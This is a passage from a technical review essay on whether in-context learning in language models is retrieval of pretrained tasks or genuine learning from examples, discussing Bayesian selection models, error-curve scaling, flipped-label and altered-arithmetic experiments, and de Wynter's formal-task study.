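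The formula fitted well. Across the three settings, the weight it gave to the memorising predictor correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with how close the transformers were to that predictor. With only three fitted numbers, it covered 11 training runs, each with a different number of tasks, and it also predicted results for combinations of tasks and training steps that Wurgaft and colleagues had left out of the fit. The measure of complexity is its weakest part. In three of the classification conditions, they had to multiply the estimated size of the generalising predictor's code by five to match the results well. Transformers trained at a constant learning rate also often stopped short of full memorisation, which the formula does not predict.

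Wurgaft and colleagues dispute Raventós and colleagues' claim that, past the threshold, more training only brings a transformer closer to ridge regression. In their regression experiments with 256 and 512 tasks, the transformers still did well on new tasks and moved closer to ridge regression, but they approached the memorising predictor faster. Raventós and colleagues measured only the distance to ridge regression, so both observations can be right. Wurgaft and colleagues think the transformers would probably have switched to memorising eventually, but this is an extrapolation from 100,000 training steps, fewer than the 500,000 to two million in the earlier work.

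Enlarging Raventós and colleagues' small model raised its threshold, and Wurgaft and colleagues found that transformers with wider layers memorised more. These results don't imply that large language models mostly memorise, because developers also train larger models on more text, and a wider range of tasks makes memorising less likely.

### Why one paper says "non-Bayesian" and the other "Bayesian"

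Raventós and colleagues put "non-Bayesian" in their title, while Wurgaft and colleagues describe both predictors as Bayesian, but they agree on the mathematics. Both predictors follow from Bayes' rule and differ only in the prior. The memorising predictor's prior gives equal probability to each of the M training tasks and zero to everything else. The generalising predictor's prior is a normal distribution over all possible coefficients.

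Raventós and colleagues were responding to the idea that in-context learning is Bayesian inference over the tasks in pretraining. They take the relevant prior to be the one that describes the training data. Their transformer was trained on only M tasks, so a Bayesian with that prior would follow the memorising predictor. A transformer that behaves like ridge regression instead is, in that sense, non-Bayesian. Their result is good evidence that Bayesian inference over the pretraining tasks cannot be the whole explanation of in-context learning.

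Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the useful question is which assumptions make the behaviour Bayesian. They add a second level, on which training works like Bayesian updating over the two predictors, with a prior that favours simple ones. On this account, ridge regression can be the rational solution for a transformer trained on a finite list of tasks, because the list is a much more complicated explanation of the data than the normal distribution.

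This dispute is largely about a word. Almost any behaviour is Bayesian under some prior, so the label carries little information until someone specifies the prior. Wurgaft and colleagues specify one, and their claim has content because they predict so much with three fitted numbers. The support of the prior changes with the number of training tasks. With few tasks, the transformer behaves as if tasks outside the training list were impossible, but above the threshold it gives weight to tasks that were never on the list.

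### When the prior dominates and when the examples do

Real text probably resembles neither a list of exact tasks nor one smooth family of tasks. Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, analyse a prior between these extremes, in which tasks come in groups. Each group has a typical task at its centre with similar tasks spread around it, and may also have its own typical inputs. They assume the model makes the best possible predictions for such data.

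Examples then re-weight the groups, changing how probable each one is, and shift the centre of each group towards the task that the examples illustrate. Lin and Lee call it task retrieval when re-weighting affects the prediction more, and task learning when shifting does. When the groups are narrow, re-weighting comes first and shifting needs many more examples.

Suppose the stored slopes 1 and −1 are now the centres of two equally likely groups, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The first example makes the group around −1 about ten billion times less likely than the group around 1. After k examples, the centre of the group around 1 has moved to (1 + 0.12k)/(1 + 0.04k).

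| Examples (all x = 1, y = 3) | Memorising predictor | Groups around 1 and −1 | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 2.40 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.28 | 2.82 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 1.78 | 2.95 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 2.60 | 2.99 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 2.95 | 3.00 |

After one example, the predictor with groups has done little more than pick the nearest stored slope. After a thousand, it has learned a slope that lies 20 standard deviations from anything typical in training. The predictor itself has not changed, so what a single system does can look like retrieval when the prompt is short and learning when it is long.

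Lin and Lee tested the same idea on GPT-4. The examples in the prompt followed an altered version of addition, which they call "biased +". The table gives GPT-4's scores under ordinary addition and under the altered rule.

| Examples in the prompt | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error measured against ordinary addition | 75.0% | 36.2% | 33.9% | 49.3% | 79.3% | 85.1% |
| Error measured against the altered rule | 100.0% | 98.3% | 95.9% | 60.5% | 24.4% | 16.8% |

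After two examples, about two-thirds of GPT-4's answers were ordinary sums, even though the examples contradicted ordinary addition. The model had apparently recognised the format as arithmetic and applied the usual rule. By 16 examples, 83% of its answers followed the altered rule, so the examples had overturned a strong preference for ordinary addition. GPT-4 may have seen altered sums like these in its training text, where puzzles often redefine a familiar symbol. The result is therefore better evidence about how strongly its prior favoured ordinary addition than about which rules that prior included at all.

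The analysis also implies that random labels should do little harm in short prompts and more in long ones, because examples first help a model recognise a task and only later help it learn the mapping they contain. Lin and Lee believe that Min and colleagues' prompts were too short to show this, so they tested more than 32 demonstrations on models that accept longer prompts, including Mistral 7B and Llama 2. Error rates eventually rose with random labels, at prompt lengths where true labels still worked well.

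Recognition can also go wrong. Lin and Lee gave GPT-3.5 an English question about the colour of apples with its Korean translation, followed by an English question about the colour of bananas. GPT-3.5 answered in Korean that bananas are yellow instead of translating the question. The inputs seem to have triggered question answering because they were questions. In Lin and Lee's theory, such a mistake can make performance worse with one or a few examples than with none, until shifting corrects it.

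Their theory covers linear tasks with noiseless examples and an ideally trained model, and they list the distance from real language tasks as a limitation. They also assume that every group has some spread. If the spread were zero, no number of examples would move the centre, and the predictor would be the same as the memorising one.

### Can examples overturn a language model's preferences?

In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Jannik Kossen, Yarin Gal and Tom Rainforth compared language models with an idealised conventional learner, which uses the labels in its data, learns the true relationship if it gets enough data, and gives every example equal weight. They tested LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models against each of these expectations on nine classification datasets, with every number of examples from zero to the most that fitted in the prompt.

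Kossen and colleagues measured the probability that a model gave to the correct label as well as its accuracy. When there are two labels, a model that gives the correct one a probability of 0.95 is as accurate as a model that gives it 0.6, but far more confident. With random labels in the prompt, accuracy sometimes barely changed while the probabilities got clearly worse. LLaMA-2 with 70 billion parameters did worse with random labels on all nine datasets. Kossen and colleagues conclude that the models do use the labels, and suggest that Min and colleagues missed much of the effect partly because they did not measure confidence.

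They also made a task that cannot have been in the training data, using private messages that two of them had sent each other. The models had to identify who wrote each message. Every LLaMA-2 model did better than chance and improved with more examples. Of all the models tested, only the instruction-tuned version of Falcon 7B failed. The models must have relied on features of writing style learned in pretraining, such as punctuation or tone. But only the prompt showed which style belonged to which person, so the models had to learn that from the examples.

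Overturning an existing preference was harder. When Kossen and colleagues swapped the labels, the models did better than chance, but their predictions remained less certain than with ordinary labels, and the difference stopped shrinking well before the prompt was full. The models had no preference between the labels "A" and "B" and learned both assignments equally easily, more slowly than with ordinary labels but faster than with swapped ones. Telling the models about the swap helped at first but made no difference once there were many examples.

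Kossen and colleagues infer that relationships learned in pretraining have a permanent effect that examples cannot overcome. Their experiments give good evidence of a lasting effect but can't show that it is permanent, because the models' context windows limited the number of examples. The difference in uncertainty also varied in size. On film reviews, it was about a third as large for LLaMA-2 70B as for the 7B version, but on news topics it was larger for the 70B version. Wei and colleagues' claim that large models override their prior knowledge concerned accuracy, and a model can be less certain and still give the right answer, so the two papers conflict less than they appear to.

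The plateau still fits poorly with the simplest Bayesian account. In the earlier calculation with two stored sentiment tasks, a few swapped demonstrations made the reversed task almost certain. A model that updated this way would become as certain about flipped labels as about ordinary ones. The models did not, so they either gave less weight to evidence that contradicted pretraining or stopped adding up evidence properly in long prompts.

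Another of their experiments supports the second possibility. Partway through a prompt, they changed the labels from ordinary to flipped, or the reverse. After equal numbers of both, the models favoured whichever kind had come last. The models were therefore weighting recent examples more heavily, which Bayesian updating on a fixed task would not do. This could keep the effective number of examples small however long the prompt is, so that a strong preference from pretraining never quite disappears.

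All the models date from 2023 or earlier, and Kossen and colleagues tested none that had been trained further on human feedback. Lin and Lee's later result with GPT-4 suggests that 16 or fewer examples can override some preferences, although they measured only error rates.

### What dependence on pretraining can show

Dependence on pretraining cannot by itself rule out learning, because every learner starts with assumptions that the data did not supply. In the worked example, all the inputs were x = 1, and no number of such examples can reveal what happens at x = 2. Ridge regression still predicts 5.9 there after sixteen examples, because it assumes that the relationship is a straight line through zero. A learner with no assumptions would have no reason to prefer that answer to any other.

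Under a narrower version of the criterion, it matters what a model needed from pretraining. The transformers that Raventós and colleagues trained on 32,768 tasks relied on pretraining for the assumption that tasks are linear and for a rough sense of how large the coefficients usually are, but they did not need to have seen the particular coefficients in the prompt. Transformers trained on 32 tasks did need to have seen them. Similarly, the language models that identified the author of a message needed pretraining to understand writing, but not to know how these two people write.

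The narrower version distinguishes a prior that evidence can outweigh from one that excludes the answer. The memorising predictor excludes a slope of 3, so more examples don't change its error. The prior with groups allows a slope of 3 but makes it about 10⁸⁷ times less probable than a slope of 1. Each example is about 3,000 times more likely under a slope of 3 than a slope of 1, so 25 examples cancel that disadvantage. Success on such an improbable task would count as learning by any reasonable standard, even though the prior made it slow.

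This distinction is clear in theory but can be hard to apply to a real model. If the groups around 1 and −1 had a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the estimate would be 1.01 after sixteen examples and 1.57 after a thousand. Someone who tested this predictor with sixteen examples would reasonably conclude that it could only retrieve. Failure on a short prompt is therefore weak evidence that the answer lies outside a model's support. Kossen and colleagues' experiments with flipped labels are an example. Most of their models gave flipped labels some weight, so the reversed task was not excluded, but no prompt that fitted in the context window removed the preference against it.

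Success is easier to interpret if researchers know what was in the training data. For a language model, they would need a searchable public training corpus, and ideally copies of the model saved at different points in training, so that they could compare what the model had been trained on with what it could do. They would still have to decide which passages count as examples of a task. A search can rule out an exact copy of a prompt, but the model might have learned the family of tasks the prompt belongs to from a thousand loosely related puzzles. In the regression experiments, transformers could learn other members of a family because they had trained on a spread-out sample of it.

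## How accuracy changes as examples are added

A model that only selects a stored task should stop improving with more examples once it has found the right task, while a model that estimates a rule should keep improving for longer. Simple calculations show how much their error curves should differ.

### Exponential and 1/N improvement

Suppose a model has stored 16,384 equally likely tasks, and each example makes every wrong task ten times less likely relative to the right one. After n examples, the wrong tasks together have 16,383/10ⁿ times the weight of the right one. This ratio falls exponentially, so about six examples are enough to identify the right task. Doubling the number of stored tasks would add only about 0.3 to the number of examples needed.

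A learner that estimates d unknown numbers improves more slowly. Averaging N noisy measurements divides the variance of the noise by N, and each of the d numbers adds an error of that size. In linear regression, the squared error on a new input, leaving out the noise in the new output itself, is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{N}\ \text{(evenly spread inputs)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{\sigma^2 d}{N-d-1}\ \text{(random inputs)}$$

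where σ² is the noise variance. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, give both versions for a noise variance of 1 and a learner that starts with almost no information. Random inputs cover some directions less well than others, which makes the error larger, especially in short prompts.

The table uses d = 8 and σ² = 0.25, as in Raventós and colleagues' experiments.

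| Examples | Selector: probability left on wrong tasks | Estimator: error with evenly spread inputs | Estimator: error with random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 62% | – | – |
| 8 | 0.02% | 0.250 | – |
| 16 | about 2 in a trillion | 0.125 | 0.286 |
| 64 | practically 0 | 0.031 | 0.036 |
| 256 | practically 0 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

With 16 random examples, the error is more than twice what the simpler formula gives. Ridge regression would do somewhat better than 0.286 because it also uses the typical size of the coefficients. As the number of examples grows from 16 to 256, the selector's curve is flat, while the estimator's error falls by a factor of at least 16.

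Xie and colleagues had covered only the limit of infinitely many examples. Wies and colleagues proved the exponential rate for a language model trained on a mixture of tasks. The ratio of the prompt's probability under a wrong task to its probability under the right one shrinks exponentially with the number of examples and with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two tasks. This divergence measures how much evidence an average example gives for the right task. Rare tasks need few extra examples, because the number required depends on the smallest prior only through its logarithm. With enough examples, the model's predictions match those of the best possible classifier for the task, so accuracy stops improving. The result holds even when the labels in the prompt are randomly flipped.

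The guarantee from Wies and colleagues applies only when the tasks differ by more than a certain amount per example, and that amount grows as the rarest character becomes less probable. With an alphabet of 100 characters, even the weaker version of this condition requires a difference of more than 6.6 bits per example. Ordinary and reversed sentiment, with the probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 used earlier, differ by only 3.8 bits. The theorem therefore doesn't cover them, although the earlier calculation showed that a Bayesian selector can tell them apart after a few examples.

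### How many bits the examples supply

The same contrast can be measured in bits by comparing a predictor that has to infer the task with one that is given the task at the start. On average, the informed predictor gives the actual output a higher probability. The gap on each example is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the informed predictor's probability to the other's. The sum of these gaps over the prompt measures how much information the first predictor had to get from the examples.

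For a Bayesian selector, this sum has a ceiling. The probability it gives to the whole prompt D is at least the prior of the right task τ* times the probability of D under that task, so

$$\log_2\frac{p(D\mid\tau^*)}{p(D)}\;\le\;\log_2\frac{1}{p(\tau^*)}$$

With M equally likely tasks, the ceiling is log₂ M, or 14 bits for 16,384 tasks. In the earlier example with swapped labels, the reversed task had a prior of 0.001, so the ceiling is 9.97 bits. The selector loses 4.2, 3.8, 1.7 and 0.2 bits on the first four swapped examples, and about 0.01 bits in total on the rest. The logarithm of the prior also appears in Wies and colleagues' bound on the number of examples.

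Estimating continuous quantities has no such ceiling. If each coefficient has a prior variance of 1, then N evenly spread examples reduce the variance to σ²/(N + σ²). The information gained about a normally distributed number is half the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the variances, so for d coefficients it is

$$\frac{d}{2}\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{N}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The information that N examples give about d coefficients grows like (d/2) log₂ N. With eight coefficients and a noise variance of 0.25, it is 24 bits at 16 examples, 32 at 64 and 40 at 256, and each further quadrupling adds eight bits.

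Together, the two results give the minimum number of tasks a selector would have to store. To gain 32 bits from its examples, it would need at least 2³² tasks, about four billion. In Raventós and colleagues' setting, ridge regression gains more than 20 bits from 16 random examples, but a selector with a list of 32,768 training tasks could gain at most 15. Their transformer came close to ridge regression after training on that many tasks, so it can't have been choosing from the list.

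In a third pattern, the right task is missing from the list, and a selector loses bits on every example, however long the prompt gets. The memorising predictor with stored slopes of 1 and −1 loses about 11.5 bits on each example with x = 1, y = 3. Measuring any of these patterns requires the model's probabilities for the outputs and the true task's probabilities, which researchers usually know only for tasks they generated themselves.

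### Regression with named and anonymous features

Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2024), in *Learning vs Retrieval*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B on regression with real data. The models predicted Indian students' chances of admission to graduate programmes, medical insurance costs in the United States, and the prices of used Toyotas and Maseratis. The prompts contained 10, 30 or 100 examples and gave one, two or three features of each case. Each dataset had 300 test cases.

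The prompts differed in how much the models could use what they already knew. One kind named the features, such as mileage. Another called them "Feature 1" and so on. A third kept the names but replaced the outputs in the examples with random numbers. A baseline prompt asked the question with only the average output and its spread, and no examples.

With 10 examples, the models did much better when given the names. They also generally beat ridge regression and a random forest, two standard statistical methods that had no prior information about cars or insurance. With 100 examples, all of these methods performed about equally well. Predictions were worst when the examples had random outputs, and they got worse as more of these examples were added, so the models must have been using the outputs. On the admissions data, where the models had also done badly without examples, the names made almost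 no difference.

Nafar and colleagues conclude that in-context learning lies on a spectrum between retrieving knowledge and learning from examples, and that more examples push a model towards learning. Their results support the idea that models do both. But the curves with and without names would converge even if a model used its knowledge in the same way however many examples it saw. Suppose the names help as much as ten extra examples. Adding names to 10 examples is then like having 20, which halves the estimation error, while adding them to 100 is like having 110, which lowers the error by only 9%.

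Nguyen and colleagues define the value of a description as the number of extra examples a predictor would need to reach the same error without it. In one experiment, a sentence in the prompt gave an accurate estimate of an unknown average, which was worth about 35 examples to an ideal Bayesian predictor. It was also worth about 35 to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 when the model could reason before answering, but only about 6 when it had to answer immediately. So a model can have the relevant knowledge in its prompt and still combine it poorly with the examples.

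The models in Nafar and colleagues' study gained almost nothing from 200 examples compared with 100. This doesn't show that they were selecting rather than learning, because an ideal learner's curve would look flat by then too. The study measured error against the real outputs, which include noise that no method can predict. A linear rule with three features and a constant has four unknown numbers, and estimating them adds error equal to about 40% of the noise variance with 10 examples, 4% with 100 and 2% with 200. Ridge regression's error had reached the same level as the models'. Regression on few features can show a difference between selection and learning only in short prompts, where the models' prior knowledge matters most.

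Even with anonymous features, the language models improved as features were added, but the improvement did not match how useful those features were. Nafar and colleagues suspect that the models had seen some of the numbers in training. If they are right, hiding the names did not fully remove retrieval.

### Curves for newer models

In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters on new, randomly drawn functions instead of real data. They gave the models between 0 and 49 points on each function and asked for the value at a new point. They compared the models with Gaussian process regression, a Bayesian curve-fitting method that was given the type of function in advance, and with a nearest-neighbour rule that copies the output of the closest point. The models' errors generally approached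 those of the Gaussian process and stayed well below those of the nearest-neighbour rule. The two larger models did better than the smallest but did not differ significantly from each other.

Akata and colleagues take this as evidence that the models do more than recall values from the prompt. However, the nearest-neighbour rule is easy to beat. They report the same variance, 0.001, for the functions and for the noise. Copying a neighbour's output adds its noise to the noise in the new output. The rule's expected error is therefore never lower than that of always answering zero, the average value of the functions. The comparison with the Gaussian process is stronger evidence, particularly for smooth functions, where nearby points have similar values.

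Nguyen and colleagues measured simpler curves on more recent models. Each prompt listed numbers drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 60 and asked for the next one. The best answer is the average of the numbers so far. After N numbers, its typical error is 60/√N, so its squared error follows the 1/N curve, at 3,600/N. The typical error after 64 numbers is therefore 7.5. With reasoning, Opus 4.6 had an error of 7.4 at that point, the same as the ideal predictor on those tasks.

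The curve shows that Opus 4.6 took its answer from the examples, but the model could already average a list. A defender of the selection view can say that it selected "take the average" as a stored task and then carried it out. The 1/N rate is therefore evidence that a model has estimated something from the prompt, but it does not show whether the model already had the procedure.

When the rule is discrete, the accuracy curve is even less help in telling learning from selection. *MatheMagic* (2025) tested models on altered arithmetic with up to 512 examples. With no examples, models scored about 20%, because ordinary arithmetic gave the right answer to about a fifth of the questions. OpenAI's GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano then improved steadily until about 32 examples and levelled off. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct rose from 19.0% with no examples to 29.1% with 8 and 34.7% with 64, while the 1.5-billion-parameter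 version barely improved. Selection predicts a plateau, but so does learning, because a model that has worked out the rule exactly has nothing left to estimate.

### Long prompts flatten curves too

An ideal selector and an ideal learner would both do at least as well on average with more correct examples, yet real models often do worse. Two smaller models in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment show how this can happen even on a very simple task. With reasoning, Qwen3.5 9B stopped improving at about 32 numbers, with an error of 11.2 at 64. The error of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b rose from 19.0 at 32 numbers to 24.7 at 64, where 62 of its 200 answers were more than 20 away from the list's true average. Error levelled off or rose because the models made mistakes in averaging long lists, not because of how many tasks they had stored.

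Other studies also find that accuracy can fall when many examples are added. In *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025), the accuracy of two Gemini models on algebraic tasks levelled off at around 10 examples and in most cases declined beyond 50. The researchers think prompt length is a likely cause. In *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse on mathematics and science questions with hundreds of examples than with eight. This may be partly because it made more formatting errors. It also presumably knew how to solve many of these problems already, which would leave little for the examples to add.

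*On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (Zou, Khalifa and Wang, 2024) compared 12 models on prompts of 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. Classification accuracy rose steadily at first, but for many models it fell somewhere beyond 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. Translation and most reasoning tasks showed no clear trend. Extra examples improved mathematics only when they included step-by-step solutions and the model was strong. By contrast, Zou and colleagues report that an earlier paper, *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), found that extra examples generally helped on tasks beyond classification, but tested only Gemini 1.5 Pro. Because the trend depends so much on the model, it is weak evidence about in-context learning in general.

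The order of examples can also distort a curve. When Nafar and colleagues sorted their examples by output value, the models did worse, and the drop was much larger with 100 examples than with 10. Increasing order pushed the predictions up and decreasing order pushed them down. The models seem to have continued the pattern in the list instead of relating the features to the outputs.

### Rising curves without a general rule

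Accuracy can keep rising as examples are added even if the model isn't refining a rule. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) found that performance continued to increase with thousands of examples on many datasets with large sets of labels. Some of that increase would happen even if the model only had to match labels to classes it already knew. If the labels are unfamiliar, a model can't give the right one for a class it hasn't seen in the prompt. CLINC150, one of the datasets Zou and colleagues used, has 150 classes. If the examples are drawn at random and all classes are equally common, a prompt with 150 examples shows on average only about 63% of the classes, and it takes about 840 on average to show every one.

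Zou and colleagues also tested whether models were looking up similar examples. They removed either the 10% of examples most similar to the test input or the 10% least similar. In classification, removing the most similar examples reduced accuracy much more. In most mathematics tasks and in summarisation, it made little difference which examples they removed. Classification also improved most reliably as examples were added, so much of that improvement may come from having a closer match in the prompt.

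Looking up an example in the prompt uses information from the prompt rather than from pretraining, so it is not task selection. A program that copies the label of the nearest example would count as a learner in the textbook sense in many settings, because its error falls as the examples cover more of the input space, but it forms no general rule. Someone who counts only rule-learning as learning would need a further test, such as removing the nearest examples and measuring how much of the improvement remains.

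### How well can the two curves be told apart?

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, fitted curves of both kinds to a case where researchers know the list of tasks. They trained small transformers on synthetic text from five hidden Markov models, as Xie and colleagues had done, and recorded how the probability of the correct next token changed with the number of examples. The law for choosing among a finite set of tasks, in its simplest form, is

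$$p_n=\frac{(P^+)^{Kn+1}\rho^+ +(P^-)^{Kn+1}\rho^-}{(P^+)^{Kn}\rho^+ +(P^-)^{Kn}\rho^-}$$

where P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities that the right and wrong tasks give to an example, ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are their priors, and n is the number of examples. The number K allows an example to count as more or less than one full update. With K = 1 and the values used earlier for swapped labels, the formula reproduces the probabilities in that table. The alternative was a power law, in which the distance to the final value shrinks in proportion to a power of n, as it does in the 1/N curve.

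When Arora and colleagues fitted the whole curve, the average error was 0.0279 for the selection law and 0.0274 for the power law. When they fitted only the first 5% of the points and predicted the rest, the selection law did better, with an error of 0.0493 against 0.0621 for the power law. It also recovered roughly equal priors for the five sources, matching how the researchers had mixed them. The selection law was the right one, since the training text did come from a short list of sources, but the fit to the whole curve gave no reason to prefer it.

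K, the weight given to each example, makes the selection law harder to rule out. If K is 0.1, each example counts for a tenth of an update, so the switch to swapped labels takes 30 examples instead of three. A slow rise in accuracy is compatible with selection as long as the model treats each example as weak evidence, and the selection view sets no limit on how weak that evidence can be.

Selecting from a stored list of tasks can be about as accurate as estimating if the list is dense enough. Suppose a model stores every slope from −3 to 3 in steps of 0.01, which makes 601 tasks. With a noise variance of 0.25, an estimator's squared error after N examples is about 0.25/N, and rounding to the nearest stored slope adds about 0.000008. The two errors become equal at about 30,000 examples, so selection looks the same as estimation in any prompt of practical length. With eight coefficients, though,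 the list would need billions of entries to match the accuracy of an estimator given just 64 examples.

A sudden jump in accuracy doesn't distinguish learning from retrieval either, because both can produce one. The selector with two stored sentiment tasks went from 0% to 100% on swapped labels with one extra example. Least squares can also jump on Garg and colleagues' noiseless functions with 20 coefficients if researchers count only exactly correct answers. Its score stays near zero until the twentieth example and then rises to 100%, although its squared error was already falling before the jump.

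### Which curves would be hard to explain

The selection view would be hardest to defend if a model's error kept falling at the 1/N rate over hundreds of examples on a task with many unknown numbers. With eight coefficients and 256 examples, the information measure implies a list of at least 2⁴⁰ tasks, about a trillion. A model could not plausibly have stored these separately, and picking from a whole stored family would amount to estimation, as it did with Garg and colleagues' linear functions. The task would also need inputs and outputs that the model couldn't have seen in training, and ideally its rule would not match a procedure as familiar as taking an average.

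The learning-algorithm view would have the most trouble explaining an error curve that flattened well above the error of a simple statistical method on the same examples. Li and colleagues found something like this when they scrambled the words of their prompts. Logistic regression kept improving, but LLaMA2 did not. A flat curve counts against learning only if the model can use a prompt of that length, however. Researchers could check this by giving the model an equally long prompt with a rule it is known to handle and testing whether every part of the prompt still affects its answers. If every part does, and the model becomes more confident in the same wrong rule as examples are added, the best explanation is that its prior gives the right rule zero or extremely low probability.

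## What happens when the test data or the task itself changes

In the experiments on accuracy curves, the test question mostly came from the same source as the examples. Researchers can also change what comes after the examples, and the meaning of a success or failure then depends on what they changed.

| Change | Example | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| New inputs for the same task | The demonstrations are film reviews, and the test is a restaurant review. | Whether the model has a rule that holds beyond inputs like the demonstrations |
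| A task outside the support | The label depends on whether a review has an even number of letters, and the model has no such rule stored. | Whether the model can do more than choose among stored tasks |
| A new use for something picked up from the prompt | The prompt describes a walk through a town, and the question is which shop lies two blocks south of the station. | Whether the model can use what it took from the prompt for another purpose |

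Failure on new inputs can be a sign of learning rather than retrieval. On the selection view, a model shown labeled film reviews selects a sentiment task it stored during pretraining, so it should handle restaurant reviews as well as film reviews. A model that learned its rule from the film reviews alone might have tied it to words like "acting". If restaurant reviews are no harder to judge, a drop in accuracy on them suggests that the model relied on the demonstrations.

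Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, trained transformers on linear regression with inputs centred on 0. The transformers got gradually worse on prompts with inputs centred on 2 and failed when the centre was 4. The demonstrations shifted along with the new input, so least squares would still have worked. The failure suggests that the transformers' procedure was tied to the range of inputs they trained on.

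### A definition that covers every test distribution

De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning, but not a robust kind. That conclusion depends on a stricter definition than the textbook one. In both definitions, the learner sees labelled examples with inputs from a distribution P and produces a rule h. The textbook definition tests h on new inputs from P, and de Wynter's tests it on inputs from any distribution Q:

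$$\text{Textbook: }\Pr\big[\mathrm{err}_P(h)\le\epsilon\big]\ge 1-\delta\qquad\text{De Wynter: }\Pr\big[\mathrm{err}_Q(h)\le\epsilon\big]\ge 1-\delta\ \text{ for every }Q$$

Here err is the share of inputs from a distribution that h labels wrongly. The new version of the requirement is much harder to satisfy than the original, although De Wynter attributes it to Valiant and describes it as a rewording that leaves the original framework unchanged. A distribution can put all its probability on a single input, where the error is either 0 or 1. To keep the error below ε for every Q, a learner must therefore be very likely to label each individual input correctly, whereas the textbook definition lets it mislabel a fraction ε of them.

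Even very simple learners fail this requirement. Suppose a learner has to find the cut-off above which numbers are labelled 1. The true cut-off is 0.504, and the learner sees 100 random numbers between 0 and 1. The closest ones on either side are 0.49, labelled 0, and 0.51, labelled 1, so it guesses 0.5. It is wrong only between 0.5 and 0.504, which is 0.4% of the inputs, but it is wrong every time on a test set drawn entirely from that gap. More examples would narrow the gap but not close it, so no number of examples would be enough.

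Learning theorists have a separate definition for this situation, PQ learning, which *Beyond Perturbations* (2020) introduced. The learner also sees unlabelled inputs from Q and may decline to answer, but it must make few errors on Q and decline few inputs from P. In the cut-off example, it could decline everything between 0.49 and 0.51. It would then make no errors and decline only about 2% of ordinary inputs, but it would also decline every question in a test set drawn from the gap. According to *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021), nobody can guarantee in general that a learner will decline few inputs from Q, because P and Q may be very different.

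*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) describes PQ learning as an extension of the conventional definition to an unknown test distribution, which implies that the conventional definition does not cover this case. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) states more broadly that any guarantee against arbitrary shift has to assume something about the structure of the problem or let the learner abstain on some inputs. De Wynter's definition does neither, and the prompts in the experiments required a label for every question.

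The claim that in-context learning fits the definition is also weaker than it sounds. De Wynter argues that the definition doesn't limit how a learner works, so a frozen model with examples in its prompt can qualify. But only experiments can show whether a given model meets the error bound on a given task.

### Nine formal tasks with up to 100 examples

De Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Phi-3.5 MoE and Mixtral 8x7B on nine tasks from computer science. Small random programs generated the data, mostly strings of symbols with little natural language, so that the models would have to get the rule from the prompt. The prompts contained between 0 and 100 examples and came in five main styles:

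- examples alone
- examples with a description of the task
- examples with a description and the code that generated the data
- examples with instructions that the model had optimised automatically
- examples with worked steps, known as chain-of-thought prompting

Each model made 1.89 million predictions. De Wynter deliberately mislabelled 5% of the items, so a model that had learned a rule perfectly would score about 95%. Eight of the tasks are yes-or-no questions, on which guessing scores about 50%.

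The table gives the language models' highest average accuracy in any prompt style and the number of examples that produced it. The averages for reversal, stack and Hamiltonian path exclude Mixtral because the prompts were too long for it. The last column gives the best result from three standard methods that de Wynter trained on the same kind of data.

| Task | Question | Best average | Examples | Standard method |
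|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | Does the string contain "abcabb"? | 94% | 50 | 87% (nearest neighbours) |
| Hamiltonian path | Does the path visit every point of the graph once? | 89% | 100 | – |
| Vending machine, checking | Is the final balance right? | 81% | 10 | 84% (decision tree) |
| Parity | Is the number of zeros even? | 80% | 100 | 95% (small neural network) |
| Maze, completing | Do the moves join two parts of a path? | 77% | 100 | – |
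| Stack | Do the operations produce this string? | 73% | 50 | 72% (nearest neighbours) |
| Maze, solving | Do the moves lead to the exit? | 63% | 50 | – |
| Reversal | Is one string the other one reversed? | 61% | 100 | 72% (nearest neighbours) |
| Vending machine, adding | What is the final balance? | 16% | 5 | – |

Average accuracy peaked at 50 or 100 examples on seven of the nine tasks. A model choosing from a short list of stored tasks would normally need far fewer, unless it treated each example as weak evidence. De Wynter also replaced the task descriptions with random words. With these descriptions, the models averaged 80% on parity with 100 examples, the same as with the best meaningful prompt, and 92% on pattern matching with 50 examples. The examples must therefore have supplied the rule or at least identified it. A language model could have stored both rules, since checking parity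 and searching for a substring are common programming exercises.

However, when the prompt included a task description, GPT-4o averaged 63% accuracy with examples that all had the same label and 62% with a normal mix. Examples with only one label can't show what separates the two classes, so the description and pretraining probably account for much of this accuracy.

De Wynter reports that the standard methods beat the language models' average on half of the tasks. However, the paper gives results for these methods on only five tasks, and they beat the average on three (parity, reversal and checking the vending machine). The best single language model beat them on all five tasks except parity. The standard methods were trained on 2,000 examples, at least 20 times as many as any prompt contained, so the comparison does not show that the language models are less efficient learners.

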